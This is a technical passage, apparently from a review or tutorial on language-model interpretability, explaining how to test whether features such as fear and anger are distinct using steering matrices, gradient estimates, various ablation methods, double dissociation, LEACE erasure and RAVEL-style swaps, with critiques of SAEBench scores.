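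Some latents did much better than the average, but only two of the twelve combinations of model, SAE type and correlation contained any latent with a selectivity above 1, and the highest score was 1.29. Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 had no consistent effect. Average selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 for Top-K SAEs on Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 for those on Gemma.

These results show that features can look distinct in correlational tests and still affect other concepts when steered, but they are weaker evidence of how often steering fails in practice. The sentences are simple and artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and both models are small. All the selectivity scores come from steering at five times the highest natural activation, where a model may respond in ways it normally wouldn't. The effects were measured with probes, and the researchers tested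 each last-layer probe on the other concepts only with unsteered sentences.

### Additive effects can still be unselective

One possible explanation for the cross-effects is that features interfere with each other, so that the effect of one depends on the state of another. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two latents at once. If the latents don't interact, the joint effect on a concept should equal the sum of the separate effects:

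$$\Delta_{\text{both}} = \Delta_{1} + \Delta_{2}$$

They compared the two sides at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest activation, with the science domain and positive sentiment as the measured concepts. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in every combination they tabulated. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in the joint effects that the prediction accounts for.)

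The latents were therefore additive but unselective. These properties are compatible because additivity concerns whether one feature alters another's effect, while selectivity concerns which concepts a single feature affects. In the invented matrix, if effects are additive, steering with fear and anger together raises fear by $2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0$ and anger by $0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3$. Measuring exactly those values would confirm that the features don't interact, yet a third of the rise in fear would come from the anger feature.

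The architecture also makes some additivity likely, because the residual stream carries both steering vectors to the last layer, where a linear probe adds up their direct contributions. The result is therefore most informative about the part of the effect that passes through the layers in between.

Additivity is still useful, because it lets the researcher cancel a cross-effect. If effects are also proportional to strength, including negative strengths, adding the "afraid" vector at full strength and subtracting the "angry" vector at 0.28 of its strength changes the emotions as follows:

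$$\text{anger: } 0.5 - 0.28 \times 1.8 \approx 0 \qquad\qquad \text{fear: } 2.0 - 0.28 \times 1.0 \approx 1.7$$

The combined vector raises fear without raising anger, although neither original vector is selective. If "afraid" and "angry" were a single feature, any combination that cancelled anger would also cancel fear. Low selectivity is therefore evidence against using one vector to control one emotion, but weaker evidence that the model can't vary the two emotions separately. The researcher has to test the combined vector on new prompts, because a combination fitted to one set of measurements is also fitted to their noise.

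### Features that detect and features that control

The latent that best indicates fear in a text may be a poor choice for making the model write fearfully. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates these roles with two scores. Both start from the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate vector to see which tokens it favours. A latent's input score measures how well the tokens its direction favours match the texts that activate it. Its output score measures how well those tokens match what the model writes when steered with the latent.

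Latents with high output scores steered far better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. Arad and colleagues tested only residual-stream latents from the Gemma 2 models, one at a time, so groups of latents may behave differently. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions were similar to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, which suggests including the other pieces of a split concept as well as the top-ranked latent.

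Correlations can fail to show what a feature controls. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) illustrates why with two numbers that are always equal in the observed data and an output that depends only on the second. A probe that uses only the first number predicts the output perfectly, which implies that raising that number by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the actual effect is zero. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the two numbers never differ until someone intervenes.

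They prove more generally that ordinary texts reveal the output's response only along directions in which activations vary from text to text. Two models can agree on every observed text and still respond differently to a push in any other direction. Correlations, probe weights and differences in means depend only on the observed texts, so without further assumptions they cannot determine the size or even the sign of the effect of such a push.

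A researcher with access to the model's weights can compute the missing information. The gradient $\nabla F(h)$ gives the rate at which an output $F$ changes as each entry of the activation $h$ changes. For a small edit $\Delta$, the predicted effect is the average of $\Delta \cdot \nabla F(h)$ over prompts. Guo and colleagues tested this prediction against one from probes in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming a country's language. They ablated single latents and checked whether each method predicted the sign of the change. Among ablations with a nonzero effect, gradients predicted the sign correctly for 91% to 97%, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for probes.

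The probes' figure is below the 50% expected by chance, but a prediction of zero counted as a miss, so the figure doesn't show that the probes usually predicted the wrong direction. The probes used only the last token. In three of the four models, for about a third of the selected pairs of task and latent, the gradient predicted a meaningful effect and the probe predicted almost none, nearly always because the latent was inactive at that token. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

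The difference also affects which latent a researcher would choose. Choosing by gradient from the same lists of candidates identified the latent with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 cases, compared with 3 for the original discovery score and 1 for the probe weight. In one example, which the researchers picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

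For fear and anger, gradients can provide a draft of the whole steering matrix. The researcher needs an output for each emotion, such as the score of a last-layer probe. One backward pass per prompt and emotion then predicts the effects of all latents on that emotion, since

$$S_{ij} \approx \alpha_i\, v_i \cdot \overline{\nabla F_j}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength, $v_i$ the direction of latent $i$, and the bar an average over prompts. It is tempting to take the latent with the largest predicted effect on fear. When Mueller and colleagues chose latents by gradient, the effects on the intended concepts were indeed much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower than before, because the method rewards any latent with a big effect, including one that affects everything. A better rule for this purpose is to require a minimum predicted effect on fear and then pick the latent with the smallest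 predicted effect on anger.

Gradient estimates of steering effects don't replace actual steering. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the estimates were nearly exact for small steps and still had the right sign for almost all latents at their highest natural activation. At five times that level, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most latents. Mueller and colleagues steered at the same multiple, so gradient estimates may have been inaccurate there.

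### Choosing the layer

A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer to steer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes that were more than 93% accurate at every layer from 0 to 25 of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect. As an alternative guide, Billa measured how often the logit lens ranked the correct next word first at each layer. This accuracy was zero up to layer 15 for all five main tasks and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect in four tasks, but only 0.1% in the fifth, geography.

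One of his demonstrations steers prompts about London towards "Paris". When he steered at layer 22, Gemma-2-2B's output placed Big Ben in the heart of Paris. Steering at layer 13, the middle of the network and a common default, changed nothing. A researcher who steered with an "afraid" vector at a layer where steering has no effect would see no rise in anger and might conclude that the feature is selective. This is another reason to require evidence that steering affects fear first.

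This is because steering works best when the vector, passed through the output matrix, gives high scores to the intended words. But most of Billa's tests have one-word answers, and an emotion can affect a whole story without making any single word more likely. For emotions, it is safer to steer at several layers on pilot prompts and pick the layer with the largest effect on the intended emotion that doesn't degrade the text too much. If cross-effects influence the choice of layer, the final matrix of cross-effects has to come from prompts that weren't used to make that choice.

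### Comparing features at equal effect

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that SAE latents differ in how much steering they need to produce the same change in behaviour. They could partly predict this amount from how crowded a latent's neighbourhood is, using only the SAE's directions, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in magnitude. These correlations are too weak to replace measuring the amount directly, and in one model crowding predicted only whether a latent could steer at all.

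The usual test is a *dose-response curve*, which shows each concept's rating at several steering strengths. The curves below are invented examples for two "afraid" vectors.

| Strength | Vector 1: fear | Vector 1: anger | Vector 2: fear | Vector 2: anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The second vector is the first at half the length, so it looks more selective when both are applied at the same strength. At strength 4, the first raises fear 1.9 times as much as anger, and the second raises fear 4 times as much as anger. At the strengths where each raises fear by 1.6, both raise anger by 0.4. Researchers should therefore compare features at strengths that have an equal effect on each feature's own concept. They should preferably do this at more than one level of effect, because selectivity changes with strength.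 In this example, fear levels off while anger keeps rising.

Independence depends on steering strength even when every effect grows linearly with strength. In the three-emotion matrix, doubling the strength of the anger feature would double its effect on fear to 2.0 and lower fear's independence from 1.67 to 0.91, although the features themselves would not change. If each row is scaled so that every feature has the same effect on its own concept, fear's independence is 1.45.

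In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived how output probabilities change with steering strength in a simplified language model, then checked the predictions on eleven real models with twelve concepts, including joy and sycophancy. As strength increases, the probability that the intended concept appears in the text mostly follows an S-shaped curve. The probability of most individual words instead rises to a peak and then falls, while a few words keep becoming more likely until they dominate.

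In a simplified model of steering, the probability of words outside the intended concept peaks at a lower steering strength than the probability of words within it. If steering a fear feature makes angry words more likely at moderate strength but less likely again at high strength, a researcher who measures only at high strength will find no change in anger, or even a fall. The model assigns every word to exactly one concept, so it doesn't describe words that are both fearful and angry, but it is a good reason to measure the columns of the matrix across the full range of strengths.

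*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* does this by measuring every behaviour at increasing steering strengths and filling the matrix with the slopes, averaged over prompts. A slope uses all the measurements and is less noisy than a difference at one strength. But it can be close to zero for a concept that rises and then falls, so the researcher should look at the curves before reducing them to slopes.

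### Separating cross-effects from damage

Strong enough steering damages any text, and raters may describe broken, repetitive sentences as agitated or angry. A rise in anger ratings then can't show how fear and anger are related. The researcher also needs to measure general damage alongside the matrix, using text unrelated to either emotion.

One such measure is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives low probability to the words that come next in ordinary text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for their simplified model that, for strengths near zero, cross-entropy rises with the square of the strength. Halving a small strength therefore cuts this increase to about a quarter, while the effect on the concept may fall only by half. They found the same U-shaped curve in real models. At very high strength the curve flattens because the steering vector overwhelms everything else in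 the activations, and the model's output no longer depends on the prompt.

They suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The researcher first finds the highest strength before the text clearly degenerates, then picks the strength below it that makes the concept most present with an acceptable rise in cross-entropy. For a steering matrix, the researcher should use the second step to pick a level of effect that all features can reach within these limits, rather than maximising each concept. A feature that can't reach that level has to be left out or compared at a lower one.

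Billa compares effect with damage by dividing the rise in the target word's probability by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. He measures that change with KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. For completing sequences such as the days of the week, the ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 and 0 at layer 13. The ratio is useful for comparing layers, but it can't replace the columns of the matrix, because a vector could leave predictions on unrelated prompts unchanged and still raise anger wherever it raises fear.

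Some effects on other concepts come from the editing method rather than the feature. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) study how a model's last step turns a vector into word probabilities in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. Adding a probe's direction to that vector raises the probe's score but can also shift probability to unrelated words. In Gemma-3-4B, steering verbs from forms such as "maintain" towards "maintains" made the unrelated word "to" more likely along the way.

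Their alternative, *dual steering*, starts from the score that the probe should reach. Among all vectors $\lambda$ with that score, it looks for the one whose word probabilities $P_\lambda$ stay closest to the original $P_{\lambda_0}$:

$$\hat\lambda = \arg\min_{\lambda:\ \beta\cdot\lambda = c} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\lambda_0} \,\|\, P_{\lambda}\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the probe's direction and $c$ the target score. With the same probe and target, probability now moved directly from "maintain" to "maintains". Park and colleagues prove that this edit changes unrelated words as little as possible if the model's probabilities split cleanly into a part for the concept and a part for everything else. Fear and anger in a story may not meet that condition, and the method applies only where a vector directly determines probabilities. The example still shows that the same probe can have large or small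 side effects, depending on the edit. Before attributing a rise in anger to the "afraid" feature, the researcher should try at least one other way of steering with it.

### When concepts outnumber dimensions

Gao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) that some overlap between concepts is unavoidable. In a space with $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can all be at right angles to each other. In their example, three concepts can vary independently, but their directions lie in the same plane. At least two of the directions must therefore overlap, so steering one concept also moves another. If a language model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, some of its concepts must overlap in the same way.

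How much overlap this forces is a matter of arithmetic. For $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, the average squared cosine between different directions is at least

$$\frac{n - d}{d\,(n-1)}$$

For three directions in a plane, this is 1/4, which corresponds to cosines of 0.5, or lines at 60 degrees to each other. For 16,384 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the corresponding cosines are only 0.014. The limit applies to the whole set and not to any particular pair, so a model could represent fear and anger at exactly right angles and let other concepts overlap more. The argument is therefore a good reason not to require every cross-effect to be exactly zero, but it doesn't justify accepting a cross-effect half the size of the main effect.

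This is also a reason to set a threshold for each pair of concepts rather than for overall selectivity. If those 16,384 concepts shared the overlap evenly, one feature's cross-effects would add up to about 222 times its main effect, for a selectivity of 0.0045, even though each cross-effect would be far too small to matter. A limit for each pair, such as 0.2 of the main effect, stays meaningful however many concepts the researcher adds.

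Cross-effects on plainly unrelated concepts can help set that limit. If steering with "afraid" changes tense, formality and sentence length about 0.05 times as much as it changes fear, then 0.05 is roughly the effect to expect from this feature on any concept. Every pair would fail a limit below that. If the cross-effect on anger is well above 0.05, it needs an explanation specific to fear and anger.

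An average cross-effect can also hide large effects on a few prompts. An average of 0.1 could mean 0.1 on every prompt, or zero on nine prompts and 1.0 on the tenth. Gao and colleagues propose that the same vector can work on one text and fail on another because the surrounding concepts differ, and they report supporting evidence from 100 concepts and several models. The researcher should look at the spread across prompts as well as the average, especially if the steered model will be used on prompts like those with large effects.

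Scaling each row of the three-emotion matrix to a main effect of 1 gives a cross-effect of 0.25 from fear to anger and 0.56 from anger to fear. Suppose the ratings use the fear and anger scales set before the experiment, and readers give fear-only stories 0.1 for anger and anger-only stories 0.1 for fear. Subtracting these baselines leaves excesses of 0.15 and 0.46. If the limit is 0.2 and the confidence intervals are narrow enough, the fear feature passes and the anger feature fails. A researcher could use the "afraid" vector to make a text more frightening without making it much angrier, but would need a combined vector to raise anger without also raising fear.

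## Ablating one feature and testing what remains

Steering can't show whether the model relies on its "afraid" feature in ordinary runs, so the researcher removes the feature and gives the model tasks that depend on fear or anger, such as predicting whether a character will flee or retaliate. What a drop in performance means depends on exactly what the edit removed.

### Zero, mean and directional ablation

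*Zero ablation* sets one unit to zero. For an SAE latent with value $z_i$ and direction $d_i$,

$$h' = h - z_i d_i$$

This assumes that zero means the concept is absent. The assumption suits SAE latents, which are zero on most texts, but not a neuron whose value is around 5 on ordinary text. *Mean ablation* replaces the value with its average $\bar z_i$ over a reference set:

$$h' = h - (z_i - \bar z_i)\,d_i$$

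Here the assumption is that the average is neutral. If half of the reference texts are frightening, the edit makes calm texts more fearful.

*Directional ablation* is the earlier edit $h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v - c)\,\hat v$ with $c = 0$, which removes the activation's entire component along $\hat v$. It needs no SAE, but it assumes that the concept lies along a single line and that zero on this line is neutral. Suppose neutral texts average 5 along the "afraid" direction and frightening texts average 8. Setting both to 0 moves the frightening texts by 8 on average, although fear accounts for only 3 of that, and moves the neutral texts by 5. Setting both to 5, with $c = 5$, moves the frightening texts by only 3 on average and leaves the neutral average unchanged.

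The choice also matters for a single latent. Other latents' directions partly overlap with $d_i$, so directional ablation also removes their contributions along $d_i$, even on tokens where latent $i$ is zero. That helps if a more specific latent has absorbed part of the concept, but it makes the edit less specific to latent $i$.

Researchers have damaged neural networks to study language since at least 1991, when Hinton and Shallice reproduced the errors of a reading disorder in a small network. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) does this with modern models. It cautions that removing a part can create states unlike any in training, so it treats the results as a stress test rather than a description of what the part normally does. A useful control is to remove a random direction, scaled to change the activations as much as removing the feature does.

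### When the two directions overlap

Ablating "afraid" also removes part of "angry" unless the two directions are at right angles. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two directions, each of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6. Removing $u$ from $v$ leaves

$$v' = v - 0.6\,u, \qquad |v'|^2 = 1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$$

The edit removes 36% of the squared length of "angry". The share removed is the square of the cosine, so it would be 64% for a cosine of 0.8 and 4% for 0.2. A model could use fear and anger for entirely separate purposes and still do worse on anger tasks after this edit.

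The remedy is to ablate only the part of "afraid" that is at right angles to "angry":

$$w = v_{\text{afraid}} - (v_{\text{afraid}}\cdot\hat v_{\text{angry}})\,\hat v_{\text{angry}}$$

Removing $w$ leaves every text's "angry" score unchanged, but it can make a frightening text look like an angry one. With the earlier vectors $s + f$ and $s + a$, where $s$ has length 2 and $f$ and $a$ have length 1, $w$ is $0.2s + f - 0.8a$. Removing it turns the activation of a frightening text, $s + f$, into $0.8\,(s + a)$, the activation of an angry text at 80% strength. The model might then fail a fear task because it now detects anger. If the researcher can estimate $s$ from other material, removing $f$ alone is cleaner because it leaves $s$, which represents a bad situation without a specific emotion.

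Neither version can test whether fear tasks depend on the shared part, because both leave most or all of it in place. If the model still does well on fear tasks, it may need only $s$ for them, so the researcher should ablate $s$ separately. If performance on both kinds of task drops sharply without $s$ but stays high without $f$ or $a$, the model is using one general signal, even though a probe can tell the two emotions apart.

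### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer the structure of the mind from brain injuries. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two patients whose cases changed theories of memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could still repeat six digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. HM's case fit the dominant theory, which held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, but KF's did not.

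Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern *double dissociation* in 1955. One patient fails the first task but not the second, and another patient, with damage elsewhere, fails the second but not the first. Teuber wanted both results because one alone might only mean that one ability is more vulnerable to damage. Tim Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this doesn't suggest two reading systems. Likewise, if ablating "afraid" impairs the fear task but not the anger task, the fear task may just be harder.

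Familiarity can have the same effect as difficulty. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained small networks on regular and irregular patterns and then damaged them. When both kinds had appeared equally often, the networks lost the irregular patterns first. When the irregular patterns had appeared 20 times as often as the regular ones, they held up better. A researcher should therefore match the fear and anger tasks for accuracy before ablation and, as far as possible, for how common such texts are.

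Getting both halves isn't enough if the researcher compares the two tasks only after each ablation. In these invented results, the model scores 90% on both tasks before ablation.

| Removed feature | Fear task, no crossover | Anger task, no crossover | Fear task, crossover | Anger task, crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Afraid" | 70% | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| "Angry" | 50% | 30% | 87% | 45% |

With or without a crossover, each ablation harms its own task more than the other task. Without a crossover, ablating "angry" gives a lower score than ablating "afraid" on both tasks. It may simply do more damage to a single system in which, as damage increases, fear performance declines steadily while anger performance holds up and then collapses. With a crossover, ablating "afraid" gives the lower score on fear and ablating "angry" gives the lower score on anger. Different amounts of damage to one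 system can't produce this if more damage never improves performance, because the milder ablation would do at least as well on both tasks. Davies, drawing on Shallice, considers the crossover more important than whether the spared task stays in the normal range.

### Can one system produce a double dissociation?

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce even a double dissociation. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn From Double Dissociations?*, challenged the inference from double dissociations to separate modules by describing two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. Touch-typing the letters "f" and "j" is an everyday example. Injuring the left index finger impairs only "f" and injuring the right impairs only "j", but nobody would conclude that typists have a separate system for each letter.

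In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) used a neural network to argue that two abilities can be impaired separately without depending on separate modules. Two patients had motivated the work. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and the other read 13% and 67%. As Bullinaria describes it, the network learned to turn the letters of 40 words into meanings and then into sounds, with "clean-up" units that corrected imprecise meanings. Removing connections early in the path from letters to meaning mainly impaired abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words, even though both kinds of word used both parts of the network.

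Bullinaria replies that the two parts still have different functions. Abstract words had fewer features of meaning in this network, so they depended less on clean-up and more on the direct path. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call such parts "modules". For the fear and anger features, a crossover is therefore good evidence that the two tasks depend on them in different proportions, but not that either task uses only one of them.

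He also warns that removing a few units from a small network can change performance sharply in either direction, which produces convincing but false double dissociations. These false dissociations disappeared as the networks grew. Language models are much larger, but a single latent can still have a large effect on a particular prompt, so the researcher should repeat the test with several prompts and, where possible, several latents per emotion.

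Davies replies to the critics that double dissociation supports separate components if they explain the results better than the alternatives do, but doesn't prove they exist. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) recommend looking for a stronger pattern, *reversed association*, which is enough to infer at least two processes. The two scores must move in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. For example, adding random noise to the activations might lower both scores, while switching from ablating "afraid" to ablating "angry" raises one and lowers the other. One of the two processes could still be general capacity, so the result doesn't identify them as fear and anger.

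### Removing a language or part of a fact

Languages provide one of the clearest examples of selective ablation. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) searched for language-specific latents in Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 sentences per language and sequences of random tokens. For each language, the researchers kept the latents active on every sentence and discarded those also active on every random sequence, which usually left fewer than five. They then removed the directions of the top two latents at each layer and measured the cross-entropy loss on 100 new sentences per language.

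Removing the Portuguese latents substantially raised the loss on Portuguese text and had a negligible effect on other languages. Removing the German, Polish or Chinese latents had the same effect for each of those languages, though the effect in late layers was weaker for Chinese. The sentences came from a collection of translations, so differences in topic are unlikely to explain the results.

English was the exception, with almost no change in loss at most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model mixes English with general concepts and spreads it over many latents. The top English latent was also barely active on English text, so removing it was a weak test, and the result is not evidence that the model lacks a separate representation of English.

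Language-specific latents respond to context as well as vocabulary. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) put Spanish text before French and Korean nouns. The nouns then activated the Spanish latent more than they did alone, and the latents for their own languages less. Languages are still an easier case than emotions, since a scene can easily be both frightening and infuriating, while a sentence is rarely in two languages at once.

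In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated two parts of a single fact, the country and the idea of a capital city. They grouped latents in Gemma 2 2B that activate together across layers, then set whole groups to zero. When asked for the capital of China, the unmodified model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China group, its top answers were still capitals, but of other countries, led by Madrid at 39%. Without the "capital city" group, the link to China remained, with "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai" each getting between 5% and 7%.

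The researchers chose these groups partly because ablating them changed the answers in this way, so testing on the same prompts can't confirm the result. They got better evidence by suppressing one group and amplifying another on prompts with different wording. The answer changed to the intended country in 96% of cases and to the intended kind of fact in 93%.

Other groups were less specific. Ablating the groups for verb tasks, such as forming the past tense, lowered accuracy to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on verb questions that didn't involve the ablated combination. Ablating the groups for country facts left accuracy on verb tasks at 100%, so a researcher who had ablated only those groups might have concluded that the two kinds of knowledge were independent.

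### Removing both features

A feature may seem unimportant because another can take its place. To find such redundant features, the researcher removes each one alone and then both together. If the losses simply add up, the loss from removing both should equal the sum of the separate losses. The *excess loss* is the difference:

$$\text{excess} = L_{AB} - L_A - L_B$$

The table shows three invented results for one task.

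| Explanation | Nothing removed | Without A | Without B | Without both | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B can replace each other | 80% | 78% | 77% | 40% | 35 points |
| Mainly A matters | 80% | 45% | 78% | 43% | 0 points |
| A and B are steps on one route | 80% | 45% | 46% | 42% | −31 points |

In the first row, the additive prediction is $80 - 2 - 3 = 75\%$, but accuracy falls to 40% when both features are ablated. Testing the features one at a time would have suggested that neither matters. If A is "afraid", B is "angry" and the task requires fear, this result counts against distinctness, because the "angry" feature can substitute for the "afraid" feature.

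Large excess losses can also occur when performance on a task holds up under moderate damage but drops sharply under more. To check for this, the researcher can remove A together with an unrelated feature whose removal does as much damage as removing B. If that also produces a large excess, the cause is probably the task rather than redundancy.

Deng, Wan and colleagues found that in some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing the top two French latents together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. The effects on Spanish and Japanese were roughly additive. In six layers, the second French latent was also one of the top two Spanish latents, which explains why the loss on Spanish text rose in some layers. The two latents therefore compensate for each other on French text, but the second isn't specific to French in those six layers.

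When the directions overlap, the researcher also has to remove them properly. Wong and colleagues subtracted them one after the other, which is exact only for directions at right angles. Suppose A and B have a cosine of 0.6 and the activation is B itself. Removing A and then B leaves a score of −0.38 along A, because the second subtraction puts some of A back. It is safer to remove the whole plane at once with

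$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

where the columns of $Q$ are directions at right angles that span the same plane as A and B.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can make up for an ablation even when the ablated feature has no duplicate at its own layer. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer increased its contribution, which they called the "Hydra effect". This happens within a single run, without retraining. Patients can also recover performance on a task, but Davies describes this as a workaround that may use intact abilities in a new way.

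Some compensation comes from rescaling. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. If an ablated feature made up 36% of the squared length, the rest has 0.8 of the original length, so rescaling makes it 1.25 times as large. Later layers can also recover the concept from other token positions or from information the edit missed.

The researcher can measure compensation by running the ablation twice, once normally and once with the outputs of all later layers fixed at their values from the unedited run. If the score for the correct answer falls by 1 in the normal run and by 3 with the later layers fixed, those layers made up for 2 of the 3 points in the normal run. Tracking the "afraid" score after the edit also helps. If it returns a few layers later, the researcher can ablate the feature at every layer and position, though this does more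 general damage.

Compensation by later layers can create a false one-way dissociation. If those layers can make up for a missing fear feature but not a missing anger feature, only ablating the anger feature will impair performance on its task, even if the model normally uses both.

### Erasing a concept from every linear reader

Directional ablation can also fail because the concept is readable along more than one direction. In *amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the researcher trains a linear probe to detect fear, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats this with new probes until they do no better than guessing. The researcher then measures how much worse the model predicts words, and compares this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could read a property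 from the language model BERT didn't predict how much the model depended on it.

Belrose and colleagues replaced the repeated training with a single formula, LEACE, in 2023. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, the edit is

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

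This subtracts exactly $\delta$ from the difference between the two means, so they become equal. A linear reader's average score is its score for the average activation, so it now gives both groups the same average. Therefore, no linear reader trained with a standard loss, such as logistic regression's, can do better than one that ignores the activation. Directional ablation of a difference-in-means vector also makes the means equal, but LEACE does so with the smallest average change to the activations. Removing a probe's direction usually leaves some difference between the means, so amnesic probing has to repeat the step.

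Today a researcher would normally start with LEACE as a strict test of whether a concept matters at one layer. Its guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to compute the means. If half the frightening texts are at +1 on some axis, half are at −1, and the calm texts are at 0, the means are equal, but a later layer could still separate them by distance from zero.

Erasing one feature directly tests whether another is redundant with it. If fear and anger were one feature, no linear probe could detect fear after anger was erased. With the vectors $s + f$ and $s + a$, removing the "angry" direction leaves 60% of the length of "afraid", so a probe could still detect fear. But this also removes most of $s$, so a decline on fear tasks would again be ambiguous.

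### Swapping a value instead of removing it

An alternative that avoids unnatural zeros is to replace the feature's value with its value from another text. For a single direction, with $h_b$ for the text being edited and $h_s$ for the text that supplies the new value,

$$h' = h_b + \big[(h_s - h_b)\cdot\hat v\big]\,\hat v$$

In 2024, Huang and colleagues built RAVEL, a benchmark based on such swaps. It uses entities with several attributes, such as cities with a country, a continent and a language. If a feature stands for language alone, replacing its value for Paris with its value for Tokyo should make the model answer that people in Paris speak Japanese while still placing Paris in Europe. The *cause* score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the new value, and the *isolation* score is the share of tests in which other attributes stay the same.

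Both scores are necessary. Replacing the entire activation can give a cause score near 1 and an isolation score near 0, while changing nothing gives the reverse. The average is about 0.5 in both cases, even though neither result is evidence of a specific feature.

To test a fear feature, the researcher could take a story that is both frightening and infuriating and swap in the feature's value from a calm story. The model should stop describing the character as afraid but still describe them as angry. The calm story must contain no anger, because otherwise the "angry" answer would stay the same even if the swap also transferred anger.

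RAVEL is now part of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran RAVEL five times on one SAE with different random seeds. The combined score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001, but the cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019. Since the combined score is the average of the cause and isolation scores, isolation must have fallen when cause rose. Researchers should report both the cause and isolation scores.

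### A benchmark score built on ablation

SAEBench also includes a score that closely resembles the ablation test for two concepts. *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) trains a probe for each class in a category, such as each of several professions. For each class, it zeroes the $N$ latents whose ablation most damages that class's probe, and compares the damage with that to the other probes. With $D_{ij}$ for the drop in accuracy of probe $j$ after ablating the latents for class $i$, and $K$ classes, the score for class $i$ is

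$$D_{ii} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} D_{ij}$$

If ablating the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 3, the score is the difference, 0.22. As in a steering matrix, the score compares the diagonal entry with the rest of its row, but it measures damage to probes rather than to the model's behaviour.

Chanin found that the score is unreliable. With $N = 50$, five runs on the same SAE gave an average of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021. Two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.083, almost as much as the average score itself, for the difference to be meaningful. With 50 or more latents, every tested SAE's score also fell as training continued, as if training made the SAEs worse.

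To check what the score measures, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. The 35 SAEs had 4,096 latents each, so they could learn roughly the most common quarter of the directions. A good score should be higher for SAEs whose directions match the true ones more closely, but only when the test uses directions the SAEs could learn. The table shows the rank correlations.

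| Latents ablated | Directions the SAE could learn | Directions it had no room for |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

At the usual setting of 10 latents, the TPP score had essentially no correlation with quality for directions the SAE had room to learn, though it should have had one. At every setting, the correlation was higher for directions the SAE had no room for, possibly because the score reflects how the SAE mixes these with the directions it learned. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP to evaluate SAEs.

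The audit is about ranking SAEs, so it doesn't invalidate every comparison of damage to two probes. A researcher comparing damage to fear and anger probes should still choose the latents again with new seeds and data. Averaging five independent runs would reduce a standard deviation of 0.021 to about 0.009, but it would not correct a score that measures the wrong thing. To address that problem, the researcher has to ablate the chosen latents while the model performs the fear and anger tasks.

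## Choosing behavioural tests: sycophancy and refusal

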